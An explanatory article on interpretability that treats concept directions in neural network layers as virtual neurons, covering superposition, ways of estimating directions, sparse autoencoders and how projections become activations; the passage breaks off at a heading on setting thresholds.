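# Treating concept directions as virtual neurons: how to measure their sparsity and selectivity

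## What it means to treat a direction as a neuron

An artificial neural network takes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its neurons. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer's activations, listed in order, form its activation vector, written a(x) for an input x.

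Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network has learned, search its activations for concepts that people can label, such as "the text is in French" or "the photo contains a dog". Sometimes one neuron tracks such a concept, but often the concept appears as a pattern across many neurons. Researchers usually describe this pattern as a direction, which is a vector w with one weight per neuron. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives the projection w·a(x). The projection is one number per input, like a neuron's activation, so researchers can also apply single-neuron measures to it, such as sparsity (how rarely a neuron responds) and selectivity (how well it separates one kind of input from another). A virtual neuron is a direction treated in this way, together with any rule that turns its projection into an activation. The rule may be an offset,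 a threshold or a nonlinear function. In the simplest case there is no rule, and the projection itself is the activation.

### A layer with three neurons

Suppose a layer of a language model has only three neurons, and its input sentences vary in three ways: French or English, legal or everyday, question or statement. Let the direction for French be w = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which has length 1.

| Sentence | Activation vector a(x) | Neuron 2 | Projection w·a(x) |
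|---|---|---|---|
| English, everyday, statement | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| English, legal, statement | (0, 3, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| English, everyday, question | (3, 0, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| English, legal, question | (2, 2, 5) | 2 | 1 |
| French, everyday, statement | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| French, legal, statement | (2, 5, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| French, everyday, question | (5, 2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| French, legal, question | (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

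For the everyday French statement, the sum is 2/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 0 = 4. Every French sentence gets 4 and every English one gets 1. Neuron 2 alone can't separate the languages, because it gives 3 for both the everyday French statement and the English legal one. Neurons 1 and 2 both rise with French, but neuron 1 also rises with questions and neuron 2 with legal language. Neuron 3 rises with both questions and legal language, so its negative weight cancels their effect on the sum.

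Neuron 2's activation is also a projection, onto the direction (0, 1, 0). Any single neuron is a direction with one non-zero weight, equal to 1. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) write f(x) for the activation vector and e_i for the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so neuron i's activation is f_i(x) = f(x)·e_i. They write f_u(x) = f(x)·u for any other direction u, which doesn't have to line up with a neuron.

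Any measure that depends only on a neuron's activations across a dataset can therefore be computed for f_u too. Examples are the average, the share of inputs above some level, the correlation with a label, and the ten inputs with the highest values. This is why Klindt and colleagues define their interpretability score for an arbitrary u. An example from language models is the automatic explanation method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise in *Automated Interpretability*. One model writes a short explanation of what a neuron fires on, another predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. The OpenAI team also scored directions this way. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the directions averaged 0.718 and the neurons 0.147. The team had adjusted the directions, but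 not the neurons, step by step to raise this score. The result therefore shows that some directions are far easier to explain than most neurons, but not how a direction chosen for another reason would score.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The main reason to treat a direction as a neuron is that single neurons are often hard to label. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, as neuron 2 does with French and legal language. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), some neurons in image models match one clean property of the input, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Even for AlexNet, an early image classifier, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and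 less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

The case against using neurons as units of analysis is weaker than it was a few years ago. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (its ordinary neuron layers, not its attention layers) are as sparse a set of units as those of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units, each with its own direction. Any serious measurement of a direction should therefore compare it with the neurons it combines, to show whether it improves on them.

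People often explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, and the two terms get confused. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, while superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The three-neuron layer has polysemantic neurons without superposition. Legal language has the direction (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and questions have (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). These two and the French direction are at right angles to each other in a three-dimensional space, so each concept has its own direction and projecting onto that direction recovers the concept exactly. Every neuron responds to two of the concepts simply because the concept directions are rotated relative to the neurons.

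Superposition starts with a fourth concept. Suppose that sentences about food add 3 to neuron 1. An everyday English statement about food then has the activation vector (4, 1, 1), and its projection onto the French direction is 3. Without the food it would be 1. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, give the general formula. If the activation vector h is a sum of feature directions f_j of length 1, each multiplied by a strength a_j, then

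f_i·h = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (f_i·f_j).

The first term is the wanted signal, and the sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with f_i. Food has strength 3 and an overlap of 2/3 with French, which gives the extra 2. A better direction for food would help only to a point, because the squares of its overlaps with the three existing directions must add up to 1, so at least one overlap is 0.58 or larger. Overlaps can be smaller in bigger layers. For example, a direction added to a full set of 4,096 perpendicular ones can have an overlap of only 1/64 with each.

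Interference also does less harm when features are rarely active. If two independent features are each present in one input out of a hundred, they coincide in one out of ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues showed that a trained network can exploit this. They generated artificial features that were zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1, then trained small networks to compress them into fewer numbers and reconstruct them. With 20 features and 5 numbers, a purely linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when the features were usually present. When the features became sparse, it stored more than five, so their directions could no longer all be at right angles. The first extra features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The experiment shows that superposition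 can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks.

This difference affects how accurately a virtual neuron can be measured. If the concepts are only rotated, a suitable set of perpendicular directions measures all of them without error. Under superposition no such set exists, and even the correct direction for French will show some activity on English text.

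### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that a concept has a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is separate from superposition; the table above satisfies it without any superposition. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, each feature of the input has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The made-up layer works this way, except that it also adds a constant (1, 1, 1). Switching a sentence from English to French adds (2, 2, −1), regardless of the sentence's other features.

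There is decent reason to expect something similar in real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that these models consist of matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions that act on one number at a time. Each neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can extract the value along a direction in a single step.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle on which some language models place the days of the week. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, projecting them onto the direction that points at Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday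 and Sunday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. A virtual neuron with a high enough threshold can still pick out Monday, but no single direction tracks which day it is. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed feature was not one of those the network represents as directions.

Lee and colleagues address this by limiting the claim to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result. They cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. A linear classifier on the model's activations distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Someone who had tested only black and white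 would have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

Researchers also mean different things by "linear". The form that fits virtual neurons best is the one in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), where the projection onto a single direction rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes two other forms. Classes are linearly separable if a linear classifier can tell them apart. Additive linearity is stricter, because changing the concept from one value to another must always move the activation vector by the same step. A concept can be linearly separable without being additively linear. If language were such a concept, its virtual neuron would separate French from English, but adding the direction to an English sentence's activations might not make them look like those of the French version.

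Any w, even one with random weights, has a projection with a measurable sparsity and selectivity, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, some w will score well for a given concept. A thorough search that finds none is evidence against the hypothesis for that concept at that layer.

### What is virtual about it

The network need not contain the virtual neuron. A researcher picks w, records the activations and computes their weighted sum outside the model. A neuron in the next layer could also compute this sum. With weights (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), a bias of −1 and a ReLU, it would output 3 for French and 0 for English.

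*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a "virtual layer" that inserts such units into a network by rotating the activation vector into new coordinates and then rotating it back. With the three directions of the example, the everyday French statement (3, 3, 0) becomes (4, 1, 1), with one number each for French, legal language and questions. The second rotation restores (3, 3, 0), so the rest of the network receives the same input as before.

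Unlike a real neuron, a bare projection has no nonlinear function of its own. This matters because the nonlinear function is what makes neurons special among all possible directions. Word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at a language model's input) have no function acting on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could therefore multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix, apply the inverse in the next weights, and have an identical model. They use the word "neuron" only for coordinates that something in the architecture singles out. By that standard, no direction in a word embedding is a neuron.

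A real neuron also has a fixed place in the network and outgoing weights. Setting neuron 2 to zero removes a definite contribution to every unit that reads from it. The projection onto w has no outgoing weights, so there is no single way to change it. Adding (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) to the activation vector raises the projection by 1, and so does adding (1.5, 0, 0), which changes only neuron 1. The virtual neuron's value changes by the same amount in both cases, but the next layer receives different vectors and may produce quite different outputs. A direction that works well for reading a concept is therefore not necessarily the right one to push along.

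### Names for the same object

"Virtual neuron" is a descriptive phrase with no settled technical meaning. The closest term in the literature may be "single direction", which *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) defines as the activation of one unit or of "some linear combination of units". Klindt and colleagues call a direction a "feature" if it is interpretable, whereas Elhage and colleagues use the word for something closer to the input property that the direction represents. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) uses the term "concept vector". *FastCAV* (2025) deals with "concept activation vectors", which come from a linear classifier trained to separate examples of a concept from random images. The units of a sparse autoencoder are usually called "latents", though *A Geometric View for Understanding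 Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls them "SAE neurons".

The word "virtual" also appears with other meanings. Chen and colleagues posit a virtual weight matrix with one row for each feature direction, whereas each row of the real matrix handles several features. They introduce it as an idealisation to keep their derivations tractable and do not extract it from a trained model. *PURE* (2024) takes one polysemantic neuron, groups its strongest inputs by which lower-layer neurons drove the response, and treats each group as a separate "virtual neuron". This splits one neuron into several units, whereas a concept direction combines several neurons into one.

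## Choosing the direction for a concept

The three-neuron example specified the French direction. In a real network, a researcher has to estimate w from recorded activations, and the usual methods can return quite different vectors for the same concept. More data doesn't always remove these differences, because some methods estimate how the activation vector changes when the concept appears, while others estimate which weights best recover the concept.

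### Methods that use labels

Suppose each input has a label t, equal to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The simplest method averages the activation vectors of each group and subtracts:

w = ā₁ − ā₀

For the eight sentences of the three-neuron layer, the French average is (3.5, 3.5, 2) and the English average is (1.5, 1.5, 3), so the difference of means is (2, 2, −1). This is three times the French direction given earlier, but the extra length doesn't matter here because multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of the inputs.

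The second method trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations and takes its weights as w. These weights are the concept activation vector, or CAV. One version, ridge regression, picks w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (t − w·a(x) − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the inputs and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Logistic regression, the lasso (which pushes many weights to exactly zero) and the support vector machine, or SVM, use other error terms or penalties. The SVM, which seeks the widest possible gap between the two groups, is the most common choice for CAVs. *FastCAV* describes a cheaper and more stable way to compute such vectors, with similar performance.

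Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the regression round. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict the activations from the label, as a(x) ≈ t·w + b. The best-fitting w is the covariance of the activations with the label, divided by the variance of the label:

w = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄) / (n·var(t))

Here n is the number of inputs, and ā and t̄ are averages over all of them. With yes-or-no labels, the covariance formula reduces to the difference of means. If a share p of the inputs has the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)(ā₁ − ā₀) and the variance is p(1 − p), so the p(1 − p) factors cancel. The formula therefore differs from the difference of means only when the labels are graded, such as temperatures. Pahde and colleagues tested it on binary concepts and left graded ones to future work.

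### Why the methods disagree

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the conflict. Let its activation vector be

a = (t + d, d)

where t is 0 or 1 for the concept and d is unrelated standard normal noise. The noise might be another property of the input that has nothing to do with the concept.

The noise averages to zero in both groups, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Projecting onto it gives t + d. The standard deviation of the noise is as large as the step from t = 0 to t = 1, so the AUROC (the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher value than a random one without it) is only about 0.76. Neuron 2 carries no information about the concept, but its value is an exact copy of the noise, so the weights (1, −1) subtract the noise and leave t, with an AUROC of 1.

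Either vector could reasonably be called "the concept's direction". The vector (1, 0) is the writing direction, the change in the activation vector when the concept appears. The vector (1, −1) is the reading direction, the weights that recover the concept. They are 45 degrees apart and aren't interchangeable. Adding (1, 0) to an activation vector raises t by 1 and leaves d unchanged, whereas adding (1, −1) raises t by 2 and lowers d by 1.

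The choice of direction changes most of what one would report about the virtual neuron. With the writing direction, the virtual neuron is neuron 1 alone, a mediocre detector, whereas with the reading direction it combines two neurons equally and detects the concept perfectly. A statement such as "the concept's direction has an AUROC of 0.76" therefore means little unless the researcher specifies which direction.

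Perfect cancellation is an idealisation. If each neuron also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best weights become (1, −0.8) and reach an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the difference of means. The second weight moves towards zero as the independent noise grows, because neuron 2 then tracks the noise in neuron 1 less closely. Pahde and colleagues derive the general rule for noise at any angle.

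Scale causes a separate problem. Multiplying neuron 1 by 10 gives a = (10t + 10d, d). The writing direction still points along neuron 1, but the weights that recover t are now (0.1, −1), which is 84 degrees away from that direction. Pahde and colleagues prove that in unpenalised logistic regression, scaling up a neuron's activations by some factor shrinks its weight by the same factor and leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of a classifier's weight is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a neuron responds to the concept, unless the researcher first puts all neurons on a common scale.

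So far the noise has been independent of the concept. When another property is correlated with the concept, the difference of means picks up both, and a classifier can do better. Suppose a researcher using the three-neuron layer collects six sentences, in which all the French ones are legal texts and the English ones are half legal and half everyday. The difference of means is then (1.5, 3, 0), which is the French step plus half of the legal step. The projection onto it rises by 9 for French and by 4.5 for legal language. A least-squares classifier on the same sentences still recovers the French direction exactly, because only that direction fits all the labels. Real data are noisier, and a classifier may well exploit the correlation too. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) lists entanglement with other concepts as one of three properties of CAVs that can mislead, along with inconsistency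 across layers and dependence on position in the image. Balancing the two groups on other properties that might matter helps with either method.

### Experiments with planted concepts

To measure how far apart the two directions are in real image classifiers, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts whose true direction they could know. They added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 skin images, and brightened 20 per cent of the images from one age group in a set of 12,611 hand X-rays. They also generated pictures of cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape.

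They could produce the same image with and without the concept, so they subtracted one activation vector from the other and treated the result as the true direction for that image. They compared each estimated direction with these differences by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also computed the AUROC of each projection. The difference of means was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, and on all three datasets, but the SVM weights separated the images better.

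This is the two-neuron pattern in a trained network, but each measure favors one of the methods. A change in the activation vector is a writing direction by definition, so the first measure favors a method that estimates such changes. The second favors the classifier in the same way.

A fairer test is whether a direction helps with another task. Pahde and colleagues encouraged networks to use the planted artefacts as shortcuts, for example to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then continued training while penalising the output's sensitivity to movement along the estimated direction. Finally, they measured accuracy on test images that all contained the artefact, so a network that still relied on the shortcut would do badly. The middle column below gives the best result among four kinds of classifier.

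| Network and artefact | No correction | Best classifier weights | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer, timestamp | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
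| Vision Transformer, brightness | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The difference of means does better by a wide margin in one row and by a few points in most of the others. On the Vision Transformer, the gap is very small. For sticking plasters, an artefact that occurs naturally in the skin images, the best classifier and the difference of means were never more than one point apart. The difference of means therefore has an advantage for this purpose, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on the network.

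The wrong direction can also make a concept appear to influence the output when it doesn't. A common test, TCAV, multiplies the gradient of the output by the concept's direction to see whether more of the concept would raise the output. Suppose the next layer of the two-neuron network reads only neuron 2. Neuron 2 contains only d, so the concept has no effect on the output, and the gradient is (0, 1). Multiplying the gradient by the writing direction correctly gives 0, but multiplying it by the reading direction gives −1, which falsely indicates a negative influence. Pahde and colleagues found this kind of error in their two-dimensional simulation, where the result for classifier weights changed with the angle of the noise. On the birds, where the class-defining part was the only usable cue, the difference of means gave the strongest possible TCAV result for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and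 classifier weights gave a weaker one. On ResNet18, every method reached the maximum.

Classifier weights are not worse in general. Pahde and colleagues still recommend them for deciding whether an input contains a concept, which is what a virtual neuron usually has to do.

### Methods without labels, and directions in pairs

Labels restrict the search to concepts someone thought of in advance. Label-free methods start from a matrix A with one activation vector per row, and people name the resulting directions afterwards.

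Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, approximates A by a product UV of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of V is a writing direction, and U holds the strength of each direction in each input. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, point out that NMF has no simple reading direction to match. Scoring a new input requires solving a small optimisation problem instead of computing a weighted sum, so an NMF component isn't a virtual neuron in the strict sense.

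A sparse autoencoder computes its latents as z = ReLU(Ea + b) and rebuilds the activation vector as Dz, with weights that minimise

‖a − Dz‖² + λ·(penalty on active latents)

Each SAE latent has an encoder direction, its row of E, which reads from the activation vector, and a decoder direction, its column of D, which writes to the reconstruction. These need not be parallel, so anyone measuring "the SAE direction" has to specify which one they mean.

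Doumanoglou and colleagues learn reading and writing directions as explicit pairs, which they call decoding and encoding directions. They treat the activation vector as a sum of writing directions s_i, each multiplied by the strength of its concept, plus a constant and some noise. Without the noise and the constant, a set of reading directions w_i recovers every strength exactly if

w_i·s_i = 1, and w_i·s_j = 0 for every other concept j.

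In the two-neuron layer, the concept has s = (1, 0) and the noise has s = (1, 1). The reading directions that satisfy the conditions are (1, −1) for the concept and (0, 1) for the noise. If the noise affected only neuron 2, the concept's writing direction would still be (1, 0), but its reading direction would change to (1, 0). A concept's reading direction therefore depends on everything else the layer represents, but its writing direction does not. When all the writing directions are at right angles, each one is also its own reading direction, up to length, which is why a single vector could serve as both for French in the three-neuron layer. Under superposition, no set of reading directions can meet all the conditions.

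Their method first finds the reading directions by clustering. Without using labels, it trains linear classifiers, each with its own threshold, so that any image patch counts as an example of only a few concepts. It then estimates the writing direction for each classifier. A further training term uses the network's own weights to align the region where the concept classifiers are uncertain with the region where the network's predictions are uncertain. Unlike an SAE, the method does not reconstruct the whole activation vector, so it can leave out parts that are only noise.

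Doumanoglou and colleagues report that learning the pair of directions jointly recovered the right directions on synthetic data with known pairs, where earlier methods failed. In real vision networks from four architecture families, the reading directions often scored better on interpretability than those of other label-free methods. The alignment term improved on the group's previous technique in three cases out of four, by up to 22.56 per cent. The evidence covers only vision, but joint learning avoids the most common mistake, fitting one kind of direction and then using it as the other.

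### Checking that one direction is enough

Every method above returns a single vector, even when the concept needs more than one dimension. On the circle of weekdays described earlier, the direction pointing at Monday separates Monday from the other six days with an AUROC of 1 if there is no noise, so you can't tell from that score that there is a second dimension.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible, and describing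 it by separate directions loses information.

Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. The first is the least information that two axes share under any rotation, which is zero for independent parts. The second is the largest fraction of points that any projection places close to zero, which is high when one part is often inactive. They grouped the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their writing directions and applied both measures to each cluster. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already identified as circular by eye, all ranked in the top 28. For the days, the two axes still shared 0.95 bits of information under the best rotation.

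They found few other interpretable cases and don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them. A model may also contain a circle without computing with it. GPT-2 has the circle of days but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better, and interventions indicated that the circle affects their answers.

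Graded concepts may also form curved shapes in activation space. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, wrote sentences from templates that varied only one quantity, and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. The activations for temperatures, ages, days and colours formed smooth, often curved shapes. Those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl. Researchers call such shapes manifolds. A concept with a single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray.

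This affects anyone who takes a direction from an SAE. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on that layer and found that the latents divided each shape into overlapping local pieces. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to a particular final digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. Such a latent can look very sparse and selective, but it doesn't measure the year. The pieces are also hard to reassemble. In a small comparison with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, grouping latents by the similarity of their writing directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to produce the correct groups. Grouping them by statistics on which latents are active together worked better.

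To check whether one direction is enough for a concept, one can average the activations separately at each value of the concept and run a principal component analysis on the averages. One direction is enough if the averages lie along a line. The later components also need checking, because Engels and colleagues found that the first often reflected intensity and that the circle appeared in the second and third. This check cannot help with a yes-or-no concept, since two averages always lie on a line. One can instead compare the difference of means across subgroups, such as legal and everyday sentences when the concept is French. If the differences point in clearly different directions, a single vector is an average of several directions.

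A circular concept requires fitting two directions together. For the days of the week, Engels and colleagues trained a pair of projections to match cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7) for day k.

### Which method to use

The choice of direction depends on its purpose. In every case, the researcher should fit the direction at the layer under study and measure it on held-out inputs, because a fitted direction can score well on its own training data by chance.

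| Purpose | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a labelled concept as well as possible | Classifier weights (reading direction) | The weights depend on the penalty and on the scale of each neuron |
| Describe or change what the concept adds to the layer | Difference of means (writing direction) | It absorbs any other property that differs between the groups |
| Do the same for a graded label | Covariance with the label | It assumes that the concept follows a straight line |
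| Find concepts without labels | SAE or clustering, or NMF if scoring new inputs by projection isn't needed | The results need naming, and an SAE may split one concept into pieces |
| Measure a circular or curved concept | Several directions fitted together | No single virtual neuron represents the whole concept |

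## Turning the projection into an activation

Some neuron measures need only a ranking of the inputs, and any projection provides one. Others depend on the values themselves, such as the share of inputs on which a neuron is active. For these, a researcher has to decide where to read the activations, where zero lies and how large a value counts as active. Most of these decisions fit into one formula:

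v(x) = g(w·a(x) + b)

Here b is an offset and g is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. An ordinary neuron has the same form, except that its w, b and g are already part of the network.

### Where to read the activations

A concept may be much easier to read at one layer than at another. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found on a set of labelled images that the separation between a concept's activations and the background improved with depth, then levelled off in the middle layers.

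Within a layer, the projection also depends on whether one measures the neurons before or after their activation function. Suppose two inputs give a pair of neurons the values (3, −5) and (3, −1) before a ReLU. With weights (1, 1), the projections are −2 and 2. After the ReLU, both pairs of values become (3, 0), so both projections are 3. The values after the ReLU are closer to what the rest of the network receives, but they lose differences that were present before it.

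Many language models use gated neurons, whose output is the product SiLU(h·p) × (h·q). Here h is the layer's input, p and q are weight vectors, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The "activation" of a gated neuron could mean the first factor or the whole product. The product is the better match for a(x), because the layer's output weights multiply the product.

In a transformer, one can also read the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that this vector's length grows exponentially with depth in several models, so a threshold set at one layer doesn't carry over to another.

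### Sign, length and centring

The sign of w matters when we apply a ReLU, because the ReLU keeps positive projections and sets negative ones to zero. Principal component analysis doesn't determine the sign, since w and −w describe the same axis. With labels, we can choose the sign that makes the projection higher when the concept is present.

An activation can also keep both the positive and negative halves of the projection. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes an SAE that keeps the activations of largest magnitude whatever their sign, so one latent can represent two opposing concepts. It did better than two standard types of SAE in probing and steering tests on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the same design reconstructed activations less accurately than its one-sided counterpart in both a language model and a vision model, and suggests that the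 training procedure may explain why the results differ. For measurement, two virtual neurons, w and −w, each with its own threshold, are safer than one two-sided neuron because the two directions may represent unrelated features, as they did in small networks studied by Elhage and colleagues.

The length of w affects which inputs pass a fixed threshold. In the three-neuron layer, a threshold of 2 separates English from French along the direction of length 1. Along the difference of means, the values are 3 and 12, so every sentence passes that threshold. Scaling w to length 1 removes this dependence on length. To compare units whose projections vary by different amounts, one can also divide each projection by its standard deviation.

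Standardising the neurons before combining them, by contrast, changes the direction. Klindt and colleagues did this when they added pairs of neurons. If one neuron has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10, the sum of the standardised values has weights (1, 0.1) on the original values.

Centring means subtracting a reference vector c from the activation vector before projecting. Because w·(a − c) = w·a − w·c, this shifts every projection by the same amount, so for a single virtual neuron it is another way to choose b. Some shift is usually necessary in the residual stream because the vectors for unrelated tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) tend to point in a similar direction, so the projection onto w can be far from zero for nearly every token.

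The choice of c determines which inputs get an activation of zero. In the three-neuron layer, subtracting the constant (1, 1, 1) gives 0 for English and 3 for French. Subtracting the average of all eight sentences, (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), gives −1.5 and 1.5, but only because half of the sentences are French. If 1 sentence in 100 were French, the average projection would be 1.03 and English would get −0.03. Centring on the concept-free inputs avoids this dependence on the proportion of French sentences.

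### Why a ReLU neuron has a natural zero

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative and then contributes nothing to the next layer, so we can call it active when its output is above zero. For a concept direction w, a projection of zero only means that the activation vector is perpendicular to w, and the network's behavior need not change at that point.

Many real neurons lack a natural zero too. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that modern models typically use smooth functions such as the SiLU, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero. For example, the SiLU turns a weighted sum of −5 into −0.03. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compared two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. After the activation function, 94.8 per cent of values were exactly zero in the ReLU version and 0.0002 per cent in the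 SiLU version. In a SiLU model, then, both the neurons and the direction need a threshold, and a fair comparison applies the same rule to both.

### The privileged basis

The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so a layer's neurons form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture makes special. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before a ReLU, which turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1), so the rotation has changed the network's computation. Without the ReLU, the two rotations would cancel, so in a purely linear space, such as a word embedding, no axis is special and there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with one.

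*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether the activation function alone can pull activations towards particular axes. Bird trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, using activation functions that acted along chosen directions instead of along the neurons. One network had 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions. Bird then swept a narrow cone around the activation space and counted how many activation vectors fell inside it. After training, but not before, the vectors clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neuron axes. Because the networks were small and Bird deliberately removed other influences, the experiment shows that the activation function can cause this clustering, but not how strong the effect is in a large model.

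Training can also favour some axes even when the architecture favours none. Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts its step size separately for each parameter and so works in the model's own coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) links this to the very large values in a few coordinates of a transformer's hidden states. These outliers almost disappeared when its modified optimiser did the same calculations in rotated coordinates. *S2D* (2026) reviews other evidence for the same cause. One outlier coordinate can dominate a projection even when its weight is small, so it is worth checking how much of w·a(x) comes from the few largest coordinates.

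### Sparse autoencoder latents

An SAE latent needs little of this preparation. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a latent with encoder weights w has the activation

ReLU(w·(a − c) + b′) = ReLU(w·a + b), with b = b′ − w·c

where training sets w, c and b′. This is a neuron's formula, with the sign, centring and offset already in place. The latent is a virtual neuron as it stands, and a value above zero counts as active.

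The offset also removes interference. In the earlier example, an English sentence about food had a projection of 3 onto the French direction, compared with 4 for a French sentence on another subject. With b = −3, the ReLU turns these into 0 and 1. A French sentence about food drops from 6 to 3, so its activation is three times that of the other French sentence, while its projection was only one and a half times as large.

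*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes the distortion to the ReLU using one number both as the cutoff for being active and as the zero point for measuring strength. The JumpReLU separates these roles. In its simplest form, it leaves values above a threshold θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With θ = 3, the French sentences' values stay at 4 and 6, and the English sentence about food gets 0. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs, uses this function with a separate learned threshold for each latent, as does *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

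TopK SAEs fit the definition less well because they keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each input. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* points out that whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. Two inputs with the same projection can get different activations. A fixed threshold can replace the TopK rule after training, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that this worsened reconstruction when it left more latents active than in training.

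### Setting the threshold

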